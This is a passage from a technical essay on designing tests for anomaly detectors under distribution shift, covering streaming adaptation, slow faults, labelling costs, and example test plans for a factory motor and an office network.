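In a streaming test, the detector sees samples in order and can keep learning. Any streaming test should follow the rule Mao and colleagues use, in which the detector scores each group of samples before updating on it and the scores are never revised. Otherwise the detector could learn to reconstruct an anomaly and then give it a low score. The test should also count computing time, as *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* proposes, because samples keep arriving while a slow method updates.

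Kim, Park and Choo adapt an autoencoder to a stream by subtracting a running average of the measurements, which removes slow trends, and by training on moments that the detector classifies as normal. These two parts can depend on each other. On one set of spacecraft measurements, F1 was 26.3% with neither part, 1.9% and 22.1% with each part alone, and 44.0% with both. A test should therefore compare the full method with each part alone and with a frozen detector.

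The method assumes that most test samples are normal. On AnoShift's FAR data, where probably about 86% of sessions are attacks, it raised the autoencoder's AUROC from 20.8% to 42.4%, a large change but still below chance.

Learning only from samples below the alarm threshold has two weaknesses. In the example above, 10% of source anomalies score below the threshold, so the detector would learn them as normal. The rule also excludes the samples from which the detector could learn most about a large shift. If a new speed raised all scores by 5 instead of 0.92, only 0.4% of normal samples would stay below the threshold, and the detector would learn almost nothing about the new speed.

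Kim, Mok and colleagues' method addresses the second problem by also learning from some samples that raise an alarm, if their features resemble those of normal validation samples with high scores. This means it also learns from more anomalies. On one server, 11% of the high-scoring samples it used were anomalies (497 of 4,332), compared with 4% of the whole test set. It also used 178 lower-scoring anomalies, so in total it learned from 72% of all anomalies in the data as if they were normal. On another server, a quarter of the high-scoring samples were anomalies.

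AUROC on the first server nevertheless rose from 71.9% to 86.7%, which Kim, Mok and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. Their method leaves the original detector unchanged and trains only a small added module, which probably limits the damage. But an average AUROC cannot show whether the detector has learned to accept one particular fault. A designer could test this by repeating each kind of fault later in the stream and checking whether its anomaly score has fallen.

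Removing the anomalies may not be enough to make adaptation work. Mao and colleagues tested a version of this method in 45 settings and found a clear gain in seven. When they used the benchmark's labels to remove all anomalies from the samples the method had selected, the number rose only to eight. When they let the method learn from every normal stretch of data, the number rose to 25, so in this experiment leaving out normal samples mattered more than letting in anomalies.

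A falling training loss is also poor evidence of success. Learning from labelled normal samples reduced the reconstruction error on those samples in all 180 main settings, but PR-AUC fell in 75 of them. The updates can also make anomalies easier to reconstruct, so the designer has to measure the scores of both normal samples and anomalies.

Methods that follow a trend are especially likely to miss slow faults. Suppose a worn bearing raises a vibration reading by 0.01 standard deviations every hour, and a running average gives the newest reading a weight of 1% and its own previous value 99%. The difference between the reading and this average never exceeds 0.01 · 0.99/0.01, or 0.99 standard deviations. After 1,000 hours, the reading has risen by ten standard deviations, but the wear alone has not triggered a detector with a threshold of 2.326 on this difference. Every stream test should include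 a fault that develops slowly and a healthy machine whose operating conditions change at the same rate.

*Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a classifier that keeps adapting over a long stream can forget its original training and accumulate errors from its own labels. It proposes detecting a change of domain and returning the model to its original state. An anomaly detector could use the same remedy. The test would then need to end with a return to the source domain, to check whether the detector still scores normal data from that domain as normal.

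### A plan for a motor and for a network

The table applies these decisions to a factory motor and an office network.

| Decision | Factory motor | Office network |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to ignore | Speed and load within the rated range, background noise | New software, staff and working hours |
| Changes to flag | Worn bearing, loose mount | Intrusion, malicious software |
| Labels | Inspection and deliberate damage at every speed | Staged attacks in every period, expert review of alarms |
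| ID test | Other days at the training speeds | Held-back days from the training period |
| Degrees of shift | 5%, 15% and 30% faster | 1, 3, 6 and 12 months later |
| Reference | Healthy recordings at each new speed | Checked normal traffic from each later period |
| Threshold | False-alarm rate of 1% on source normals | Number of alarms that analysts can review, set on source data |
| Hard case for adaptation | Wear over several weeks | An attacker who increases activity slowly |

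For the motor, each of the four conditions could have 1,000 healthy ten-second recordings and 100 recordings of faults, ten from each of ten damaged motors, for a total of about 12 hours of sound. The references for the three new speeds would need another 3,000 healthy recordings, or about eight hours, but no more damaged motors. Using the same damaged motors at every speed prevents a change in fault type from being mistaken for an effect of speed. However, recordings of the same motor are not independent. If all ten give the same result, the standard error of a 90% detection rate is 9.5 percentage points, compared with three for 100 independent recordings.

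On the network, the main difficulty is finding the attacks that the detector misses. With the daily figures from the alarm example, analysts would review about 109 alarms and could calculate precision from them. Only one attack would remain among the almost 9,900 events without an alarm, so checking 1,000 of those events at random each day would find one missed attack every ten days on average. Staging attacks is a much faster way to estimate the detection rate, but it covers only methods that the staff know about. Attacks that look like earlier normal traffic, as in AnoShift's FAR data, should form a separate group.

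Statistical methods can reduce the labelling needed by combining labels for some samples with a model's predictions for the rest. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tests such estimates of the detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC under covariate shift, in simulations with 50,000 samples each. The estimates require knowing or estimating each sample's probability of being labelled. An operator who chooses the samples for review can record this probability and make it higher for high-scoring samples.

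### The case against strict rules

The full plan may be too expensive for many operators, and stricter standards, such as a statistical guarantee for every group of users or machines, would add to the cost. *ShiftBench* (2026) tests methods that try to give such guarantees. Given a trained classifier, labelled calibration data and a target distribution, each method either certifies that the classifier's precision is high enough for a group or abstains. Across 38 data sets and nine methods, the benchmark recorded no false certificates in 19,600 trials designed to provoke them. A method that always abstained would also issue no false certificates, so the benchmark also ranks methods by how often they certify a classifier whose precision is high enough.

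Such guarantees are harder to get for anomaly detectors because calibration requires labelled anomalies. The guarantees also assume covariate shift, an assumption that fails if the same kind of event becomes more likely to be an attack. They depend on how common each kind of input is in the target domain relative to the source, and estimating this ratio can take a lot of data. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) reports that a usable certificate needs far more samples when the method must estimate the ratio than when it is known in advance. In the study's one test on real data with a change of domain, the method issued no certificates.

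A fixed list of permitted changes also lets developers train a detector to ignore exactly those changes, as may have happened with image detectors whose training distortions overlapped with the test conditions. A high score is then weak evidence of how the detector will handle unlisted changes. The designer can publish the general rule, such as "any speed and load within the manufacturer's limits", but keep some of the test conditions secret. Scoring the public and secret conditions separately would show whether developers had fitted their detectors to the public ones. The designer would need to replace the secret conditions regularly, which raises the cost again.

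These objections are good reasons to build the test in stages, but not to leave out the written rule or the fixed threshold, which take little effort. Recording 1,000 healthy samples at a new speed would be enough to detect a rise in false alarms from 1% to 8%, and requires no faults. It would not reveal missed faults, so an operator who depends on the detector for safety would still have to damage some motors to test for those.
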